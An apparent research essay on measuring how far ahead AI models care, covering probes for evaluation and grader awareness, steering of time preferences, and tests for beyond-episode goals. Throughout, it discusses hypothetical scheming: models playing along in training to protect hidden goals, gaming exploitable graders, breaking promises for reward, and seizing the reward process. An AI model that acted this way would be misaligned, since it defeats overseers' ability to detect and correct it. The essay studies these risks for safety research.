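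The signal was only weakly related to what the models wrote. Another language model rated whether each response showed awareness of being tested, and at least 93.9% of every model's responses scored zero. The correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores was below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. Yet steering along the probe's direction did make some models mention tests more often. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly concludes from other experiments that detecting an evaluation, acting on it and having a steerable representation of it can vary partly independently.

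Heidari and colleagues compared several stages of training in the Olmo models. After pretraining, before any reward, the base models already separated tests from real prompts to some degree. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened this signal, which changed little afterwards. So the credit boundary can't have created the distinction, although reinforcement learning could later train behavior that depends on it.

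It is also unclear what the probe detects. Mathematics problems and honesty tests differ from ordinary chats in subject and style, so a model could separate them without representing who will read its answer. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on cues in a prompt's format and more on cues in its context. The signal in more capable models may therefore be closer to a judgment about the situation.

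### A direction for "training episode"

Anthropic looked for signs that a model is aware during training that a grader will score its work. The researchers studied a version of Claude Mythos 5 that differed from the final model in important ways. They recorded its activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" and compared them with those after similar phrases, one of which added "in a training episode", while others also mentioned a grader. The differences gave them directions to look for in real training transcripts.

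These directions were more active in coding environments where Anthropic considered the graders easier to exploit. Most of the grader awareness in the natural language autoencoder's descriptions also came from those environments, and it increased as training went on. The model rarely mentioned a grader in its text. The awareness usually seemed passive, but some descriptions suggested that the model was choosing actions to satisfy a grader.

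Steering against grader awareness made the model write fewer remarks that flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behavior in those environments also fell. Of these studies, this one comes closest to meeting the second requirement of the twin test, because editing an internal representation changed what the model did for reward. But the edit mainly changed how the model presented its work, and Anthropic didn't offer the model a choice between rewards on either side of a boundary.

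Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside the company. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so the habits must also depend on other features of the prompts. Anthropic's later assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

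A direction for "training episode" does not represent where the episode ends, despite the words in the prompt. The researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and looked for awareness anywhere in the model's text. A representation of "this is graded training" could stay active from the first token to the last without marking where the episode starts or ends. Both twins would train in the same graded environments, so both could have this representation to the same degree.

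### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used a design closer to the twin test. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers avoided putting the claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

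Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models came from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For a late checkpoint, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the model's behavior came to depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewards.

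This is strong evidence that beliefs about grading can control choices. But the experiment doesn't locate those beliefs in the activations, and it can't show whether any internal variable follows the credit boundary, because both copies had the same history of credit. Researchers could adapt it so that one copy's documents say the grader scores only the first of three tasks, and the other's say it scores all three. If the first copy then chose 1 point in the first task over 3 points in the last, and the second copy chose the 3 points, their beliefs about where scoring ends would be affecting their choices.

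### Knowing where an episode ends and caring about what follows

Suppose a coding agent knows that a grader will score its work when the tests finish. Adding notes would help whoever maintains the code next year, but would lower its score by 0.1 points. An agent that cares about the maintainers may write the notes anyway. An agent that cares only about its score skips them, and so does one that wants influence over the code next year, because a high score makes developers less likely to retrain it.

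All three agents could represent the end of scoring equally well, and a perfect probe for it would give the same reading in each. The third agent may need the most accurate representation because, like the robot in Hubinger and colleagues' example, it plans to behave one way while training can still change it and another way afterwards.

The adapted experiment would have trouble distinguishing the first agent from the third, because both might follow the score as long as they believed it counted. Højmark and colleagues note that their own measure has the same problem, since a model that wants reward for its own sake and one that wants reward in order to protect another objective look alike while oversight is present. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to keep the score fixed, vary what happens after scoring ends, and see whether the agent's choices change.

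## How far ahead a model cares, and how that could be checked

A test that fixes an agent's score and varies what happens afterwards measures how much the agent cares about later outcomes. We can describe this with time weights, which have nothing to do with the weights of a network. If r(t) is how good an option's outcome at time t is by the model's own standards, the value of the option is

V = Σ w(t)·r(t)

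where the time weight w(t) is how much outcomes at that time count. The valuation horizon is how far ahead w(t) stays large enough to affect the model's choices. For an agent strictly bound to an episode that ends at time T, w(t) is 0 for every t after T. The formula describes a pattern of choices, and a network could follow that pattern without calculating a sum.

### What training data leaves open

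In the gold-coin example, the reward didn't favor a ten-minute goal over an all-time one. This is because, if the simulator resets at minute 10 and no choice has outcomes after that, every later term in the formula's sum is zero whatever the time weights w are. The data therefore can't determine w after minute 10.

Training can constrain how much an agent values points after an episode ends only if the agent's choices affect those points. Suppose option A gives 3 points at minute 5, during the episode, and nothing later, while option B gives 2 points at minute 5 and 4 at minute 20, after the episode ends. If the agent gives points within the episode a weight of 1 and points at minute 20 a weight of w(20), A is worth 3 and B is worth 2 + 4w(20), so the agent chooses B if w(20) is above 0.25. Training counts only the points at minute 5, so it pushes the agent toward A. But an agent with w(20)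 = 0.2 already chooses A, so training on this choice would not correct its weight. To expose a weight of 0.01, the developers would have to offer more than 100 points at minute 20 for each point given up at minute 5, and they would still have tested only the weight on minute 20, not the weight on next year.

Carlsmith argues that goals don't come with time limits by default, and that making a model indifferent to later consequences takes extra work. A model that gets five minutes for each mathematics problem might still care whether anyone solves it after the time is up. Training would penalize the model if it spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, but would have nothing to penalize if the model simply worked on the problem.

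The units of t are also uncertain. Carlsmith imagines an assistant that learns to finish each task within 100 clicks or keystrokes because training sets that limit. A hundred clicks might take a minute in training and a month in use, if the user is slow to reply. He thinks this makes goals that reach past the episode more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it stays within a span of calendar time.

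Abram Demski gives a more general formula in *IID vs Myopia*, where the weight on a reward depends on both the decision and the reward. Under what he calls episodic myopia, rewards outside a decision's own episode have zero weight. This differs from ordinary impatience. In a ten-minute episode, an episode-bound agent at minute 2 cares about an outcome five minutes away, but at minute 9 it doesn't, because the outcome falls in the next episode. An impatient agent that always looks ten minutes ahead cares in both cases. An experiment that tested for this only at minute 2 couldn't distinguish the two agents.

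### Sooner or later in a small language model

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model weighs sooner rewards against later ones. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, has 36 layers and answers without first reasoning in writing. In the paper's formula, a reward of r after a delay of t is worth λ(t)·r, so λ plays the same role as w.

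Researchers trained probes to distinguish short-term answers, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting", from long-term ones, such as "Culture-building and capability development". None of these answers contained words about time. Accuracy rose from about 80% at the first layer to 99.2% at layer 26, but stayed near 50% when the labels were shuffled. The same probes were more than 95% accurate on answers that did mention time. The 80% at the first layer suggests that much of the contrast can be detected from word choice, before the network has done much processing.

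To find out which parts of the network affect its choices, the researchers copied a component's activations from one prompt's run into another's and measured how much the answer changed. Across 71 pairs of investment prompts, attention at layer 24 had the largest effect. Probes, this copying method and two sets of gradient-based estimates all identified layers 17 to 35, but that range only loosely locates the relevant parts because it covers just over half the network. The region also isn't specific to time, since another probe could tell from layers 19 to 31, with about 95% accuracy, whether a chain of arithmetic contained earlier errors.

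The researchers also followed the choice from token to token, using 4,588 prompts in which the user either set a deadline, from seconds to centuries, or set none. At the end of the user's message, the activations were ordered by deadline but barely indicated which option the model would choose. The chat format then adds four tokens before the reply: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant". Over these four tokens, attention converted the graded deadline information into a preference for one option. By the fourth, the activations for the two choices were clearly separate, so the model had chosen before it wrote a word. A turn boundary can therefore strongly affect a model's computation, but this one comes before every reply, regardless of where training stops assigning credit.

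Steering could change the preference. Adding a vector from the layer-26 probe to the activations at layer 22 multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4 on 20 held-out questions, which would turn an even choice into 77% to 23%. The vector worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate. At slightly higher strength, the model's writing became incoherent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the steering evidence suggestive.

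### A preference that ignores the deadline

The model also had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. The prompt asked for the option with the greatest benefit within a stated period. When that period was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time.

When there was a deadline, the model mostly chose whichever option came first, though its answers look like indecision. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it gave the same answer in at most 6% of cases. With no deadline, it chose the larger sum about 96% of the time in either order. So a model can have a stable preference for later rewards, and activations that keep deadlines in order, and still fail to use a deadline when it chooses.

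Larger models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 chose the deliverable option 95% to 100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models used a crude rule of taking the earlier payment for any deadline under ten years. But the larger sum arrives at exactly ten years, so that rule gives the right answer here. Better evidence for their view is that the smaller Claude models became sensitive to the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years.

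The time weights depended on how the researchers measured them, so an inspector would get a different valuation horizon for the same model from each method. Psychologists often model human impatience with the time weight w(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where t is in days. On a standard questionnaire, k was 0.0025 for a Qwen3-4B model and 0.013 for human controls. Money 100 days away therefore had a time weight of 0.80 for the model and 0.43 for the humans. But when the researchers varied the later amount until the same model switched its choice, the median k was 0.018, which gives a time weight of 0.36. After reasoning in writing, the model even chose $31 today over a guaranteed $620 in a week.

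### Steering a larger model

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) ran related experiments on Qwen3-32B. They averaged the model's activations separately over long-term and short-term answers, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. This direction classified 96% of held-out answers correctly when the answers mentioned time, and 77% when they didn't.

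Steering at layer 44 greatly changed held-out choices. The model chose the long-term option 76.8% of the time without steering, 33.7% with strong steering toward the short term, and 93.1% with strong steering toward the long term. Random directions of the same size changed this share by at most 5.6 percentage points.

They then asked whether to take one sum now or a larger one later, a kind of question they hadn't used to find the direction. The result was the ratio between the two sums at which the model was indifferent. If it needs $2 later to give up $1 now, its time weight for that delay is 1/2, assuming that twice the money is twice as good. The averages below cover 12 delays, from an hour to ten years, with steering at layer 40:

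| Steering | Later amount needed to give up $1 now | Implied time weight |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the short term | $8.34 | 0.12 |
| None | $2.67 | 0.37 |
| Toward the long term | $1.12 | 0.89 |

The gap between short-term and long-term steering was widest for a ten-year delay. With short-term steering, the model took the money now even when waiting would have paid 100 times as much, the highest ratio offered. The ratio needed to make it wait was more than 56 times as high as with long-term steering, which implies that with long-term steering it would wait ten years for less than $1.80 for each dollar it could have now.

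The vector added in these interventions was large, more than a third as long as the model's normal activations. Mráz and Shenk also warn that the direction may not isolate time. Long-term answers tend to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term answers more urgent and practical, so steering may change an answer's style along with its time horizon. The money questions make it likely that the direction partly represents time, because "now" and "in 3,650 days" differ little in style.

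### Time in the prompt and time in training

Both studies measure how a model treats time spans described in a prompt. When Qwen3-32B advises a user to wait ten years for $500, the user would do the waiting and receive the money. The model only writes a few words. A financial adviser can recommend a thirty-year plan in a one-hour appointment without caring what happens to the client afterward. Similarly, a model could give patient advice because it gets high scores.

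Conversely, a model that wanted influence over its developers next year might recommend taking the cash today if users liked that answer. So the weight a model's answers give to money ten years away is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how far ahead the model itself cares.

A literal reading of the results would also count too many models as having beyond-episode goals. A reply to a money question takes seconds, so any model that gave some weight to next month's payment would have such a goal, including nearly every model that gives sensible advice about savings. In the twin-model test, both copies could have this same direction from pretraining.

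These methods could still be useful for studying how a model weighs consequences for itself. For example, researchers could test whether the direction found using money questions predicts how an agent trades its score on its current task against access to tools on later ones. If it does, the model uses some of the same internal computation for both kinds of choice. Mráz and Shenk point out that a model would be hard to evaluate from its outputs alone if its internal time horizon differed from the one in its answers.

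### Caring about the output itself

One way to avoid the problem of finding a boundary is to look for a goal that doesn't depend on later outcomes at all. In a comment on *IID vs Myopia*, Evan Hubinger distinguishes objectives over the state of the world, over an agent's own experience, and over its output. Take a model that translates a letter:

- With an objective over the world, it might want the recipient to understand the letter. It then has a reason to influence the recipient, and Hubinger thinks such objectives turn too easily into general attempts to control events.
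- With an objective over its own experience, it might want to observe a high rating. Hubinger worries that this kind of agent could gather resources to run simulations of itself having the experience it wants.
- With an objective over its output, it wants the text to be an accurate translation. What happens after it produces the text makes no difference to how well it has done.

To prevent deceptive alignment, Hubinger wants the last kind, where w(t) is 0 for everything after the output. Nobody then has to decide whether the episode ends after the reply, the conversation or the training run. Carlsmith describes a similar case, a model that cares whether its reply is honest but is indifferent to what the reply leads to. Such a model has no goal beyond the episode, even if it has no concept of an episode.

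Limiting a model's concern to the short term wouldn't by itself stop it from choosing among self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a model publicly predicts whether a bank will fail, and customers withdraw their money if the forecast is bad. Either forecast could make itself come true. A model that cared only about the accuracy of this one forecast could still pick whichever would more reliably cause the outcome it predicts. Hubinger wants a model that just tries to make the best prediction it can. He accepts that it might still make a self-fulfilling prediction, but this doesn't worry him much if nothing in the model is choosing among such predictions to serve another goal.

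Another comment points out that "output" should mean the output as the program formally defines it, not the physical state of the memory chips that store it. A model whose goal was to keep certain chips in a certain state would have a goal about the world, and a reason to protect the building they are in.

### Rewriting a goal about the world

A reply to Hubinger's comment objects that any goal about the world can become a goal about outputs. Take a model that wants as many gold coins as possible to exist in a century. For each possible reply a, calculate

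U(a) = expected number of coins in a century, given reply a

U is a function of the output alone, and a model that maximizes U behaves exactly like the original. So a rule that allowed every function of the output would allow every goal.

Hubinger agrees. He had considered requiring a simple function, but decided that simplicity wasn't the right test. He wants "a function of the output that doesn't go through the consequences". U fails this condition because calculating it requires predicting the reply's consequences.

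His answer meets the objection, but it means inspectors can't rely on a list of the network's choices, because the same preferences over replies can pass or fail depending on how the network computes them. Researchers would have to find the network's predictions about the effects of its reply, edit them, and see whether the reply changes. If editing the prediction of how a reader will act on a translation changes the translation, the model's goal isn't just accuracy.

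This check is hard to apply to many useful tasks. A coding model has to predict what its program will do when run, and a good medical answer depends on what the patient is likely to do with it. The inspector would have to separate consequences that are part of the task from those the model pursues for other reasons.

A network can also pass a check for short-sightedness and still have long-term effects. Training could build in a habit of writing replies that had good long-term results, so the network would not need to forecast those results when it writes. Or the model might aim only to write what a far-sighted planner would write. Its own goal would not extend beyond the text, but the text could be a fifty-year plan that someone might carry out.

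### Concern for the model's own future weights

Researchers could look for signs that a model cares what training does to it. They could give it the same task twice and credibly tell it that its answer will lead to an update in one case and not in the other. If its behavior differs, the effect on its weights probably matters to it. The scoring has to be the same in both cases, because a model that cares only about reward would also respond to a difference in scoring.

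A positive result would be evidence for part of Hubinger and colleagues' first condition for deceptive alignment, without anyone needing to know where an episode ends. It wouldn't show how far ahead the model's goal extends, which might be only to the next update. It also wouldn't show that the goal is bad, since the goal might be to keep the model's successors honest.

The check would miss a model that pursues long-term goals by other means, such as leaving notes in memory files or persuading users. It would also miss a model that makes no attempt to protect its weights because it doesn't expect good behavior in training to preserve its goals. Carlsmith considers it far from obvious that playing along with training protects a model's goals as well as the standard argument for scheming requires.

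Experiments could show whether protecting a goal in this way is feasible. Carlsmith describes a design in which researchers train a model to express hatred of the user in episodes labeled "Deployment" but not in those labeled "Training". They then train it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and check whether the hostile behavior survives. If it does, the experiment shows only that such a pattern can outlast training, because the researchers put the pattern there and it could have survived without the model trying to keep it.

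### Giving up reward for later influence

Researchers can check this more directly by offering the model a trade, such as a lower score now for more computing power, access or money to use for its goals later. By varying the delay and the size of the offer, they can map w(t) over hours, weeks and years without defining where an episode ends. If a model gives up 1 point now to receive something in a month that it values at 10 points, its time weight at one month is at least 0.1.

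If the trade is real, it is stronger evidence than the model's answer to a question about a user's savings, because the model itself gives something up. But it doesn't prove that the goal reaches beyond the incentivized episode. A model that Jiang and colleagues trained across several attempts might accept a worse first attempt because training had rewarded it for later ones. The inspector could learn that the model gives some weight to next month without knowing where the incentivized episode ends, but would need to know that to say the model has a beyond-episode goal.

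Carlsmith is optimistic about such trades before a model has situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is a model in training. Developers can offer it coins now or more coins later, then train against the patient choice. Once a model understands its situation, the same test can fail completely. A model that wants coins over all time might take the coins now because waiting would reveal its goal and lead to an update. Developers could not tell its choice from that of a model that cares only about the present.

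Carlsmith suggests two ways around this. One is a trap, a fake opportunity that looks real. To build one, developers could train one model to distinguish real situations from simulated ones, and another to produce simulations that fool it. The other is what he calls an honest test, in which developers give the model a secure environment with enough freedom and resources that pursuing its true goals there serves them better than waiting. For a model whose goal is to do a lot of mathematics, a large computing budget might be enough. For a model whose goal is to control the world's resources, no safe offer could match what it might gain by waiting, so this test works worst for the most dangerous goals.

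### Comparing checkpoints

Hubinger's case for catching non-myopia early suggests a third check, comparing a model with its own earlier versions. Researchers could offer every checkpoint the same choices between reward now and more reward later, and look for a lengthening horizon. They would need to measure every checkpoint on the same scale, but they wouldn't need to know where an episode ends. For example, if a model would initially give up $1 now only for at least $3 in a month, but after a week of training would do so for $1.20, its choices have shifted toward later reward.

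*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) infers a model's objectives from how its responses change during training. It gives a language model responses from successive stages of another model's training and asks it which distinct objectives the other model seems to be optimizing for. Each proposed objective has to show a clear trend and make sense to an ordinary reader. A similar method could detect growing attention to later consequences where a fixed set of questions would miss it.

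A longer horizon on the trades would be a good reason to inspect the training data and rewards, but it could have a harmless cause. In the deadline test, for example, a change in ability could look like a change in how far ahead the model cares. If Qwen3-4B learned to read deadlines correctly, its rate of choosing the ten-year option under a two-year deadline would fall from 50% to 0%, because the money would arrive too late. Its horizon would seem to have shrunk, although only its reading of deadlines had improved.

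The comparison also can't detect a horizon that was long from the start. The first checkpoint of reinforcement learning might already have a long-term goal from pretraining, and every later checkpoint would match it. A model that had learned to hide its goal could also keep its answers the same across checkpoints.

Even a real change in how far ahead a model cares might not be gradual. Carlsmith describes a model that starts with a mix of habits and competing impulses, then settles into a coherent long-term goal, perhaps when it reflects on what it really wants. Such a model may have no well-defined short horizon to measure beforehand. He also considers whether gradient descent could lengthen a goal's time horizon because a scheming model would earn more reward. Each small step would have to raise the reward, and making a model care about two weeks instead of one might gain nothing if it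 still couldn't escape correction in that time. Carlsmith doesn't rule this route out, because networks have so many adjustable numbers that his intuitions about which paths exist may be unreliable.

Researchers could also compare models trained with different episode lengths. Carlsmith proposes this for models without situational awareness, to see how their horizons generalize. The credit boundary would probably be shaping what models care about if a reward window ten times as long produced a horizon ten times as long, but probably not if all the models cared equally about next year. Carlsmith thinks researchers first need to know how long the episodes are, but they only need to know which model had longer episodes to see whether the horizon changes with episode length.

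### A month and a trillion years

A critic could reply that this worry about boundaries is exaggerated. People can tell a child from an adult without knowing exactly when childhood ends. Likewise, we can recognize that a goal about the next trillion years extends beyond a model's episode without knowing whether that episode lasts five minutes or a month.

Carlsmith's discussion of long episodes supports this reply. He imagines training in which the update for each action depends on that action's consequences a month later. A month, he writes, is still very different from a trillion years. No training process on Earth can directly punish a model for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion, because no update can depend on what happens there. The basic argument against expecting models to have goals about the distant future is therefore as strong for month-long episodes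 as for five-minute ones.

The arithmetic supports the critic here. For a six-month training run, the possible episode boundaries might range from one minute to the whole run, a factor of about 260,000. But a trillion years is two trillion times as long as the run. A model that gives up reward for the sake of a future that distant has a beyond-episode goal under every definition in that range, so the lack of a clean internal boundary doesn't affect how such goals are classified.

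Unclear episode boundaries cause more trouble for goals that extend days or weeks ahead than for goals with very short or very long horizons. If a coding agent's goal is for its edit to survive until next week, that goal extends beyond the episode if the episode is one response, but perhaps not if the developer trains on users' reactions over the following month. If training on users is continuous, the episode has no outer limit. Many of the goals developers want models to have, such as writing code that still works next month, fall in this range.

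A model can also be dangerous without caring about the distant future, so a check that looked only for trillion-year goals would miss some dangerous models. Carlsmith notes that a model trained on month-long episodes that wants only reward within the month would have a reason to support a plan to seize control of the reward process, if the plan would bring it reward before the month ended. *Myopia Mythology* describes agents that plan a moderate distance ahead and would burn the planet for a short-term gain. It suggests that a highly intelligent one might see far enough ahead to take over the world but not far enough to run it well.

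Longer episodes may also make goals that extend far beyond the episode more likely, even though they don't directly train for such goals. Carlsmith's main reason is that a model trained on months-long episodes gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, and a long-term goal could draw on those habits and skills. He also has an intuition, which he can't see how to justify, that a model trained to care about the next year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes.

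Some developers may want models with long horizons, like a company that rewards a model's actions now for their likely effect on long-term profit. Carlsmith worries that forecasts of these effects are too noisy to separate one long-term goal from another. A supervisor might see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to other people. The company wants such a model to have a long horizon, and finding one wouldn't reveal which long-term goal the model has.

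The critic's comparison also assumes that someone can observe the goal, but a model that cares about the next month and one that cares about the next trillion years may both work hard for a high score today. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could use a network's internal representations to distinguish prompts about seconds from prompts about centuries, but a model can represent a century because the user mentioned one, whether or not it cares about what happens that far ahead.

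For many safety decisions, an inspector could base the limit on how far ahead a model may care on the harm in question instead of the length of the training episode. Suppose that by taking control of the reward process, a model would lose 1 point now and have a 10% chance of gaining 50 points a month later. The expected gain is 5 points, so the plan is worthwhile if w, the weight the model gives a point one month away relative to a point now, is above 0.2. That threshold is the same whether the training episode lasted five minutes or a year.
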